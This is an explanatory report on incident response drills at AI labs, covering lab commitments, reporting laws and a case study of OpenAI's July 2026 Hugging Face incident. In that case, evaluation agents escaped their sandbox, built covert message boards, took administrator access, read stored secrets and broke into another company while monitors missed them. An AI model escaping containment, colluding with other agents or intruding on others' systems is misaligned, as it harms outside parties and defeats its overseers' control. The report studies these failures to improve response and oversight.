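# Incident response drills at AI labs and the evidence that they work

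## What is an incident response drill?

An incident response drill is a rehearsal of how an organisation will handle an emergency. Fire drills are the most familiar example, but hospital teams also rehearse cardiac arrests, airline crews rehearse engine failures in simulators, and many companies rehearse break-ins to their computer systems. AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), have the same reasons to rehearse as any technology company. They have more reasons because they hold files that foreign intelligence services would like to steal, and because they run AI agents that can cause an emergency without any attacker.

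Official guidance almost always recommends drills, but most of the evidence on whether they improve the response to a real incident comes from medicine, aviation, disaster management and ordinary computing rather than AI labs.

### Incidents, plans and playbooks

An incident is an event that harms, or may soon harm, the lab's systems, data, people or outsiders and that needs an organised response. Most events on a computer network are not incidents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US standards agency NIST, counts every login attempt as an event. Someone often has to investigate a worrying event to find out whether it is an incident. The guide uses the definition of an incident in a 2014 US statute, which covers actual and imminent threats to the confidentiality, integrity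 or availability of information. A password on a public website is therefore an incident even before anyone has used it.

Congress wrote that definition for computer security, and it is a bit narrow for an AI lab. A chatbot that starts giving users dangerous instructions is an emergency for the lab, even if every file and server is intact. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, is a research agenda that draws on more than 20 experts. They judge that established practice fits data leaks and privacy breaches, but they find no clear ways to detect or repair model theft, tampering with a model, or misbehaviour by the model.

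Incident response means containing, reducing and recovering from harm while an incident is still going on. At an AI lab, according to Gekker and colleagues, this can mean revoking customers' access to a model, isolating the servers that run it, freezing the pipelines that fine-tune it, rolling back to an earlier version that the lab knows is safe, or restricting what its agents may do. Several of these steps cut off paying customers, so someone must have the authority to take them. Reporting the incident to a regulator is a separate task. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warns that a duty to report incidents does not give a company the ability to respond to them.

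The incident response plan states in writing who does what. A playbook is the part of the plan that gives the steps for one kind of incident, such as a stolen key. Nobody can write detailed steps for every incident, so Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to cover the most common ones, plus any procedure they would need in a hurry, such as rebuilding the main login system.

An incident response plan relies on assumptions, for example that the person it lists will answer the phone at night, that she has permission to take the steps it assigns her, and that the button she has to press works. A drill tests these assumptions before a real incident.

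### Three forms of drill

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a scenario without touching real systems. A facilitator presents the scenario and asks questions about roles, coordination and decisions, according to *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), an older NIST guide that the 2025 one still refers readers to. At an AI lab, the facilitator might tell the heads of security, legal and communications that a journalist has forty private user conversations and wants a comment within two hours. Half an hour into the exercise, the facilitator might add that the journalist has published early. This is an inject, a new piece of information that forces a decision.

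AI companies have taken part in exercises of this kind. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran one through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), it lasted four hours and brought more than 50 experts from governments and companies, including OpenAI, to Microsoft's offices in Virginia. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, that the company also runs its own "preparedness exercises", in which teams discuss a range of scenarios; Anthropic declined to comment. Curi's article is mostly about the political aftermath of an AI catastrophe, so it is weak evidence on whether either lab rehearses routine incidents such as a leaked key.

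In a functional exercise, teams go further and carry out their real tasks in response to a simulated incident. The *HSEEP manual* (2020), the US government's doctrine for emergency exercises, describes a realistic exercise run in real time, with evaluators who compare what people do with what the plan requires. Any movement of equipment is usually simulated. At an AI lab, the exercise might begin with a false alert at 2 a.m. reporting that an employee's account is copying model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The security engineers on duty would then search the logs in a replica of the production system, lock a dummy account and draft the message to wake the chief executive.

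A live exercise acts on real systems or moves real people and equipment. The *HSEEP manual* calls the largest version a full-scale exercise and says it is typically the most complex and expensive kind. An AI lab could run a small live exercise by warning the teams that depend on a production key, revoking the key, and timing how long each service keeps accepting it, though this could cause a real outage.

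The *HSEEP manual* uses "drill" more narrowly, to mean practicing a single operation. The broad sense, any rehearsal of the plan, suits AI labs better because a two-hour conversation and a live key revocation can both expose faults in the same playbook, though different ones. For example, the conversation may show that two executives each believe the other can shut down a model, but it won't reveal a bug in the shutdown script.

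### Drills and red-team tests

Labs talk much more about red-teaming than about drills, and the two are easily confused. NIST's glossary defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt by an adversary to compromise an organisation, carried out to assess its security. The red team plays the attacker and produces a list of weaknesses, such as an unpatched server or an employee who gave away a password over the phone. It can do this without the lawyers or communications staff hearing about the attack. A drill can start from the assumption that the attacker has already got in.

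Red-teaming and incident response drills can overlap. If a lab's red team attacks without warning the defenders, and someone records how the defenders detect the attack and respond, the lab has run a live exercise as well as a security test. The defenders get no practice if the red team breaks in unnoticed and then writes its report. Gekker and colleagues treat the two as separate jobs. Their experts ranked specifications for red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness and incident response playbooks third.

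People in AI use the term "red-teaming" even more loosely. It often means prompting a model to see whether it will produce something harmful. Curi also uses it for executives' worst-case planning, which by her account consists mainly of educating members of Congress. So a lab's statement that it red-teams its models is not evidence that it drills its staff.

### What a drill can do

NIST describes the purposes of the 2006 guide by Grance and colleagues as training personnel, exercising plans and testing systems. The guide treats these as separate activities and uses the word "test" only for equipment. Its examples of a test include cutting the power to a component and checking whether a chain of emergency phone calls reaches everyone within a time limit.

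For example, a lab might rehearse its response to a leaked key for the storage that holds its model weights.

- **Training people.** The engineer on call learns where the revocation page is, and after a second attempt can do the job in three minutes.
- **Finding faults in the plan.** The playbook tells her to get approval from a manager who left the company in March.
- **Checking a tool.** She revokes the key, the screen confirms it, and the key goes on working for another forty minutes because some servers keep a stored copy of the old permissions.

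A tabletop exercise could have revealed that the manager had left, but finding the problem with the stored permissions would have required an exercise on the real system or a very faithful copy of it. An engineer could find that problem alone at her desk, without anyone else learning anything about their role in an emergency.

A drill can also serve one purpose well and another badly. If a tabletop breaks down in the first twenty minutes because nobody can agree who is in charge, the lab has learned something valuable about its plan, but the participants may have practised very little. A drill that runs smoothly is harder to interpret, because either the plan is good or the scenario was too easy. Nelson and colleagues say that exercises both provide information for evaluating a response programme and prepare staff, but they do not say which kind of exercise does which. The purpose is clearer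 in the second of the two AI tabletops described in CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, which was meant to find faults in a plan. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft playbook for working together on AI security incidents, and CISA planned to incorporate the lessons into the playbook.

### What an AI lab can lose

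Model weights come first on most lists of what an attacker might steal. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Gekker and colleagues put the investment behind the weights in the billions of dollars, and add that a single insider could carry off years of research in minutes. Source code and research methods are also worth stealing. Gekker and colleagues cite a former Google engineer convicted of taking thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, including designs for custom hardware.

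A lab also holds its users' conversations, in which people discuss their health, their employers and their legal troubles. Exposing these would mainly harm people outside the lab. Unreleased plans, such as launch dates and research directions, are valuable to competitors while they stay secret. Credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to a system) are worth little in themselves, but an attacker can use them to reach the lab's other assets.

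What the lab can still do after a loss depends on what was taken. It can revoke a stolen credential within minutes if the revocation tool works. It cannot take back leaked source code, but it can replace any passwords in the code and fix flaws that readers might find there. Stolen weights and conversations are worse, because nothing the lab does will make them secret again. In those cases, a fast response helps mostly before the thief has finished copying. After that, the lab's work is mainly to warn people, deal with the authorities and find out who did it.

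This is why the response cannot stay inside the security team. If user conversations leak, security engineers fix the flaw while other engineers work out whose conversations they were. Lawyers establish the reporting deadline, by which the law requires the lab to notify an authority or the people affected, and communications staff write to users. If the suspect is an employee, human resources and the staff who control access to the building join in. Nelson and colleagues list all of these departments and add senior leaders, who may have to approve the shutdown of a critical service. They also report that when NIST published the previous edition of their guide in 2012, a separate team could usually finish with an incident in a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months.

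In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), OpenAI describes formal response plans, including protocols for AI safety incidents, with response leads, on-call rotations and coordination across research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy teams. The Frontier Model Forum mentions that external lawyers, forensic consultants and government agencies may also take part. With so many people involved, many faults are likely to occur when one group hands work to another. For example, lawyers and engineers may start counting a reporting deadline from different moments, which a security team that practises alone would not discover.

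### From rehearsal to result

A drill, such as a lab rehearsing its response to a stolen key at night, improves a real response only if several steps happen in order. A failure at any step can erase the benefit.

1. **The drill exposes a fault.** The engineer on call finds that she lacks permission to revoke production keys.
2. **Someone repairs the fault.** The after-action review, a structured discussion and report after the drill, produces a corrective action with an owner and a deadline, and the owner actually changes the permission.
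3. **People retain the skill.** Eight months later the engineer on call, possibly a different one, still knows what to do.
4. **The real incident is similar enough.** The thief has taken one of the lab's own keys, and not a key that only a cloud supplier can revoke.
5. **The outcome improves.** The lab shuts the thief out sooner, and less data leaves the building.

As a hypothetical example, if each of the five links held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). That estimate is probably too low, because not every link is strictly necessary. A corrected permission keeps working even if everyone has forgotten the drill, and a well-practised engineer may work around a fault that nobody repaired. Still, a lab can do the early steps conscientiously and gain nothing if the actual incident is one it didn't anticipate.

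Existing guidance is more detailed on how to follow up a drill than on whether drills improve the response to a real incident. The *HSEEP manual* gives detailed instructions for recording weaknesses and tracking corrective actions until someone completes them, but it does not show that organisations which follow these instructions respond better. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that regular tabletop simulations would help staff remember emergency protocols and the lessons of past close calls. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure it. The Frontier Model Forum states that organisations with playbooks, tested escalation procedures and existing outside contacts are better placed to respond, but it cites no study for this.

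Studies of drills tend to test one effect at a time. Researchers can count the problems listed in after-action reports to show that drills expose faults, then audit a year later to see how many were fixed. To measure retention, they have to retest people months later, since a test on the same afternoon shows only that people learned something. Questionnaires in which participants report feeling better prepared are weaker evidence than any of these, because people can feel prepared and be wrong.

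Comparing real incidents at organisations that drill and organisations that do not would test the whole chain at once, but it would not show which link made the difference. A more serious problem is that well-run organisations are likely both to hold drills and to respond well, so the drills may get credit for good management in general. Even if a study of hospitals avoided this problem, hospitals might be too different from AI labs for its results to apply. The same is true of aircraft carriers and air traffic control, the classic high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations with very few serious accidents. Their crews practise routines that stay much the same for years, while an AI lab may replace the system it is protecting several times between one drill and the next.

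## What have AI labs promised, and what does the law require?

Two labs have promised in writing to hold drills. OpenAI did so in 2023 and dropped the promise in 2025. Anthropic did so in 2024 but has since rewritten the policy that contained it. The laws that cover AI labs mostly require written plans and prompt reports, while nuclear plants, grid operators and EU banks must also hold exercises.

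### OpenAI's yearly safety drill

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) was the company's first policy on catastrophic risks from its models. In one clause, OpenAI promised to run "safety drills". It reasoned that some emergencies would move fast, that it needed a default response to the foreseeable ones, and that practice would build "muscle memory". It also wanted to stress-test the response against the pressures of its own business and culture. This last reason is unusually candid. In a real emergency, whoever wants to stop a launch has to overrule colleagues who have worked on it for months.

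OpenAI's promise to hold drills was fairly weak. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that advises OpenAI's executives on severe risks, would call for drills "at a recommended minimum yearly basis". The executives made the final decision, and the board could overrule them. The Preparedness team, which evaluated models for dangerous abilities, would manage the drills. The clause named no scenarios or participants, and OpenAI did not promise to publish anything afterwards.

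The promise lasted sixteen months, until OpenAI published the second version of the policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). That version mentions drills only in its list of changes, where OpenAI wrote that it would "deprioritize safety drills" and shift its attention to continuously red-teaming its safeguards and assessing how well they work. OpenAI called this "a more durable approach".

One argument for the change is that a lab that releases models every few months learns little about its current safeguards from a test it held last year. Some of the new measurements also cover part of the response, such as how long staff take to fix a newly discovered jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules). But attacking a safeguard to see if it holds doesn't show whether an executive will stop a profitable product in the middle of the night on incomplete evidence, which is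 roughly what OpenAI wanted to find out in 2023. "Deprioritize" is also vague, since a company can keep holding drills after it stops promising them.

The 2023 document contains an imaginary case that would have made a good drill. In it, staff discover a better way of prompting a model and forecast that within six months a new model's hacking abilities will reach the "critical" level. The advisory group and the chief executive agree to stop developing the model until adequate protections are in place.

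In August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The company was also dealing with a security incident involving its models and the AI company Hugging Face. It stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI did not mention whether anyone had rehearsed such a decision.

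The August post also contains a new rule that would be easy to drill. If OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A drill could show whether all three teams answer, whether they agree on what "conclusively" means, and whether anyone stops an expensive run once the 30 minutes are up. OpenAI did not announce such a drill, but it said it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

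In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommended a structured written argument about risk before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. Under the accompanying guidelines, training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time, according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news summary by Bu (卜). Each of the senior leaders who review the argument could also veto the run. An automatic pause doesn't depend on a well-drilled engineer being awake, but someone still has to test it, and people still have to decide when to restart.

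It isn't clear who at OpenAI would run a drill today. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. But OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Anthropic and the other labs

Anthropic's promise was more specific. Version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main policy on catastrophic risk, took effect in October 2024. In it Anthropic undertook to write procedures for emergencies and to run exercises to make sure it was ready for them. It gave three scenarios:

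- pausing a training run because the model has reached a dangerous level of capability;
- responding to a security incident that involves model weights;
- responding to a severe jailbreak or another vulnerability in a released model, if necessary by restricting access to it.

These are good choices because each could force the company to take a costly step quickly. The policy did not set how often to hold the exercises.

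It is harder to establish whether the promise is still in force. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a web page, logs changes to the policy. It describes version 3.0, of February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite, and by late May the policy had reached version 3.3. The notes on these versions cover topics such as capability thresholds, risk reports and outside review, but do not mention exercises. Because the notes are summaries, the omission doesn't show that Anthropic dropped the commitment. Still, it is odd to leave this unclear, and OpenAI at least listed its own change openly.

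The same page shows that a lab can publish its lapses without much harm. When Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year in October 2024, it disclosed that one round of model evaluations had finished three days late and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques. It could publish a similar note about exercises, giving the date, the scenario, how many faults it found and how many it had repaired. More people could now ask about exercises, too. Since April 2026 the policy has let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. Employees have a channel for informal questions about possible violations of the policy.

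Anthropic's security plans of October 2024 included hiring outside experts to simulate sophisticated attacks, including attacks by insiders. Anthropic described these plans as non-binding. The stated aim of the simulations was to find vulnerabilities, so they would be red-team tests rather than drills.

The other large developers seem to have promised less. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework deal mainly with how to recognise a dangerous model and how to protect it. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 is closer to a response plan. It outlines a response in which the company would notify law enforcement, revoke users' access and, if necessary, temporarily shut a system down, but it sets no timetable for practising these steps.

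### Promises, reported drills and published results

Outsiders can judge whether a drill found any problems, and whether the lab fixed them, only if the results are published. From a written promise they can learn what the lab intended at the time, and from a reported drill, that something took place.

OpenAI's statement to Curi about its "preparedness exercises" is a reported drill, but the spokesperson gave no dates, scenarios, participants or repairs. The spokesperson added that the company does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. The executives in Curi's article think the first catastrophe will most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet or even power and water, and many people in the industry told Axios that they expect a major event within six to twelve months. If they believe this, they have a strong motive to rehearse. Anthropic declined to comment, but that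 is not evidence that it doesn't rehearse, since companies decline to discuss security for many reasons.

CISA's two tabletop exercises of 2024 are better documented. The second, held in September at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, tried out a playbook that CISA published in January 2025. The playbook explains how AI companies and their partners can voluntarily share information about security incidents and vulnerabilities, and what CISA will do with that information. It also has checklists of what to include.

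At least one exercise with AI companies helped produce a public playbook. But the playbook would not help an engineer revoke a key, and it contains no assessment of how well the participants performed.

No AI lab appears to have published the results of an internal drill. OpenAI has been more open about real incidents. In September, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues internally. A real incident is in some ways better evidence than a drill, because nobody chose the scenario to be easy. But to judge whether practice had helped, readers would need to know whether the people involved had rehearsed anything similar.

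Labs have a fair reason to keep full drill reports secret, since the reports list their weaknesses. But an attacker would gain very little from learning, for example, that a lab held four drills last year, found 31 faults and repaired 26 of them within three months.

### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to regulating incident response at AI labs. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they identify and respond to "critical safety incidents". Developers must also report these incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law does not require drills.

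SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A lab does not have to report leaked source code, a stolen key or a dishonest employee under SB 53 unless the event also meets this definition.

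OpenAI's response to these rules shows how a lab can comply without drills. It wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet the baseline requirements of SB 53 and of the EU's code for general-purpose AI. The framework describes separate response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity incidents. Under the safety plan, staff judge whether an event is an incident, rate its severity and notify the right teams. Response teams then contain the incident, look for its root cause and work out whether the company must report it. OpenAI promises to assess the framework document at least once every twelve months, but it does not promise to exercise either plan. Even after a real incident, it commits only to a retrospective "if needed".

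SB 53 may discourage labs from promising drills. A large developer must comply with its own published framework, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a lab that promised a yearly drill in that framework would be legally required to run it. OpenAI keeps the framework it wrote for regulators separate from its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance framework for California. Having separate documents lets a lab make ambitious promises in one and stay cautious in the one California enforces. A lab that wanted to bind itself could include the drill in the enforced document.

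New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, and is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could ask for proof that a response plan works, though reviewing paperwork doesn't test the plan as a drill would.

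The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which itself requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Code is broader than SB 53 on security, because signatories must report a serious breach, such as the theft of model weights, even if nobody is hurt. Its security measures include independent red-teaming and an incident response team, but not a regular exercise for executives, lawyers and communications staff.

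### Data protection, securities law and several deadlines at once

Older laws apply to many of the incidents that the AI laws leave out. If a lab exposes the conversations of European users, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires it to notify a data-protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the lab must also tell the people affected. The GDPR comes closer than SB 53 to requiring rehearsal, since companies must regularly test and evaluate their security measures, but a lab could meet that duty with technical tests alone.

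California's breach law requires notice to residents if an intruder acquires their unencrypted personal information, but it covers only listed kinds of information, such as medical details or a login with its password. A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 also requires companies listed on US stock exchanges to tell investors about a cybersecurity incident if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably care about it.

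| Rule | What the lab must report | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious security breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
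| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| GDPR | Breach of personal data | 72 hours to the authority; "without undue delay" to people at high risk |
| California breach law | Breach of listed personal information | 30 days to the people affected |
| SEC rule | Material cybersecurity incident | 4 business days after the company decides that it is material |

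The deadlines start at different moments, which makes them harder to meet than they look in the table. If a listed lab learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that an intruder has copied its model weights and a batch of European users' conversations, the GDPR notification is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday and the EU report on the weights on Saturday.

The SEC's disclosure period hasn't started yet, because it begins only when the company decides that the theft is material. The company must make that judgement without unreasonable delay. If executives decide on Wednesday that the theft is material, the disclosure is due the following Tuesday. California's AI law requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury.

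The company would have to send its first notifications while engineers were still trying to find out what the intruder took. The facts would be incomplete, and a carelessly worded notification could contradict another. The GDPR allows a company to supply information in stages, and the EU Code provides for follow-up reports, but someone at the company has to know this when the incident is discovered. Reporting deadlines are therefore a good reason to hold a drill even where no law requires one.

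### Industries that must hold exercises

Regulators in other industries require companies to rehearse. CIP-008, a cybersecurity standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, applies to large parts of the North American power grid and requires operators to test their incident response plans at least once every 15 months. Within 90 days of a test, they must record any lessons, update the plan and tell the people whose roles have changed. They must also notify the authorities within one hour of deciding that a reportable incident has occurred, far less time than any AI law allows.

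A tabletop exercise or a response to a real reportable incident is enough to satisfy the grid standard. If lawmakers copied this rule for AI labs, a lab could comply with one meeting every 15 months, which would still be more than SB 53 requires.

EU banks have stricter duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. All but the smallest must test their response and recovery plans at least once a year, including for cyberattacks and switches to backup systems. They must also test their crisis communication plans. Regulators require some of the more important institutions to undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years. The attackers imitate real criminals or spies, and only a small group inside the bank knows in advance, so the attack also tests how the defenders respond.

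US nuclear plants have had the most extensive duties. Federal rules have long required each plant to exercise its emergency plan every two years, with state and local authorities taking part in the exercises for the surrounding area. The scenarios must vary over an eight-year cycle so that staff do not just memorize one accident. Between exercises, plants must hold smaller drills to maintain particular skills, such as taking radiation readings or reaching people by phone.

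A legal duty to hold exercises doesn't prove that they work, and a nuclear accident can harm thousands of people in ways that a leaked product plan cannot. But a lab that believes its models could cause a catastrophe can't easily argue that its response needs less practice than a bank's. The nuclear rules also require plants to correct the weaknesses that an exercise reveals, which OpenAI's promise of yearly drills never included.

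## Who should take part, and who decides?

The best-documented emergency response at an AI lab is probably OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the break-in, and how they handled each one helps show whom a lab should include in its drills and which decisions it should settle in advance.

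### Alerts and decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI published the sequence of events in August in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The first warning came in late May, when an internal team noticed an agent using a message board that agents had improvised to reach one another. The team also noticed agents accessing the internet without permission.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well models can exploit software flaws, and saw that agents were using an internal software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue.

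Late on 4 July, the agents used that service so heavily that it went down. After another alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service with tighter restrictions and reported the flaw to its developer. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI did not notice that agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC, or that they were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July.

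Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had touched its data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of access permissions inside OpenAI. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, in which it also found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies were almost certainly investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

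Containment took longer. On 20 July responders blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere, cut the research sandboxes off from outside networks and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the main model's family and locked up the weights. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. On 29 July staff shut down one more version of a model from the family, which they had missed.

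Some other accounts give slightly different dates. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) puts both the outage and the clean-up on 4 July, based on a conference talk that OpenAI gave three weeks before the report. The report is more detailed and probably more reliable.

An outside review, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), examined what the agents did, mostly from 7 to 13 July. The reviewers were two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They did not cover OpenAI's response, including its investigation process and planned repairs, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. OpenAI says that the security firm CrowdStrike validated its key findings, but the account of who decided what is still essentially OpenAI's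 own.

### Detection, escalation and authority

OpenAI failed to detect the break-in at Hugging Face while it was happening. It found out about a week later, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run this software on the evaluations in question. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable because, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company improved the software's ability to catch this kind of behaviour using what it learned from the investigation.

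A tabletop exercise would probably have missed this gap, because the facilitator usually begins by announcing that an alert has gone off. In a live exercise, someone could have found it by planting harmless signs of a breakout in a real evaluation, telling nobody, and timing how long a human took to notice.

People at OpenAI did notice the warnings of May and June. One team saw the message board in late May, and responders saw it again on 27 June. But according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response on 5 July did not know about it. They treated the incident as a break-in to one piece of software, which they repaired competently. The repair happened to wipe the message board, and agents built a new one on 8 July.

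Drills are well suited to exposing this failure of escalation. In a functional exercise, the facilitator could give one fact to a research team on Monday and another to the security team on Wednesday, then stage an outage on Friday. The exercise tests whether the person who decides on the restart learns both facts before deciding.

Security experts outside the company have been harsh about this period. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), an article from the security advisory firm IANS, Jake Williams argues that OpenAI's security team clearly knew that agents were exploiting the service and still did not add enough monitoring to catch the next attempt. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". The criticism is hard to answer on the facts OpenAI has published, though it is easier to make in August, with hindsight, than during a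 holiday weekend in July.

The call to Hugging Face on 17 July is an odder case. As Willison notes, Hugging Face had publicly said that autonomous AI agents were behind the attack. OpenAI had cleaned up after its own agents less than two weeks earlier, but apparently nobody connected the two. In most security drills the attacker is an outsider, so staff get no practice in asking "could this be us?" A scenario in which the lab's own model turns out to be the attacker would at least prompt them to consider the question.

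Three decisions also raise the question of authority.

The first was the advice of 27 June. It isn't clear whether the on-call staff lacked the power to stop the evaluation or had it and judged that they didn't need to use it. OpenAI's word, "advised", fits either reading. A lab could distinguish the two with a simple drill in which it gives the same alert separately to six people from the on-call rota and asks each one whether to stop the run and whether they are allowed to. If their answers differ, the lab has no rule for making that decision.

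Someone allowed the evaluations to restart on 7 July. OpenAI has not said who it was or what conditions the restart had to meet. People rehearse stopping things far more than restarting them, although in this case the restart caused the damage.

On 19 July, responders first stopped a run 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created a new administrator account. OpenAI has not said how much of that time its staff spent investigating, getting permission and operating the tools. A timed drill would let a lab measure these three delays separately, which is useful because each needs a different fix.

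None of this shows that a drill would have prevented the break-in. A lab that held one in the spring of 2026 would quite likely have chosen stolen weights or a bad jailbreak as its scenario, and learned little about a swarm of agents. But the problems with passing on information and deciding who could stop what were ordinary, and almost any demanding scenario might have exposed some of them.

### OpenAI's four changes

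OpenAI says that having separate response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity was a problem because agents' behaviour doesn't always fit neatly into either category. The company is therefore adding to its AI safety plan a four-part protocol for misalignment, meaning model behaviour that goes against what the developers intended.

The first is a set of escalation triggers, graded by severity. OpenAI gives three examples of behaviour that may require escalation: trying to get around a boundary, coordinating with other agents or runs without authorisation, and circumventing another company's security controls. The late-May sighting and the alert of 27 June would both have qualified. With a trigger, the on-call engineer no longer has to judge whether strange behaviour is serious enough to escalate.

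The triggers are hard to set. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. If every unauthorised message paged somebody, the pager would be useless within minutes. With too high a threshold, a lab would be back in the situation of 27 June. OpenAI has not published its thresholds, so outsiders can't judge them.

The second part is the escalation protocol, which sets out where a warning goes after a monitor or an employee raises it. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of spotting concerning activity, and severe alerts page people at any hour. The route for employee warnings matters as much as the route for automatic ones, since a human team made the first sighting in May.

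Third, OpenAI will specify which teams must join the response. It mentions alignment, safety, security and post-training (the staff who shape a model's behaviour after its initial training). If such a rule had applied on 5 July, the response would have included someone whose job covers the risk of agents cooperating.

The fourth part is decision rights, which state in advance who may take steps with serious consequences. OpenAI's list covers pausing or ending an activity, isolating systems, ordering other containment measures, coordinating notices to affected parties and approving the return to normal. The last is the most welcome, given what happened after 7 July.

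These fixes are sensible, and each addresses something that went wrong. OpenAI did not include a drill, which is unfortunate because nobody has used the protocol yet. IANS recommends that companies update their response exercises to cover agents that pursue a legitimate goal in unintended ways.

### The functions and their hardest decisions

An AI lab needs more kinds of expertise in an emergency than most companies do. The table lists the functions a lab should be able to call on and the decision likely to be hardest for each. In a good drill, participants have to make several of those decisions rather than just describe their jobs.

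| Function | Task | Hardest decision |
|---|---|---|
| Incident commander | Directs the response, assigns tasks, keeps a log of decisions | Whether to declare an incident while the evidence is thin |
| Security | Works out what the intruder reached and shuts it out | Whether to cut the intruder off now or watch a little longer to learn how far it has got |
| Infrastructure | Stops workloads, isolates servers, rebuilds systems | Whether to take down a shared service that hundreds of healthy jobs need |
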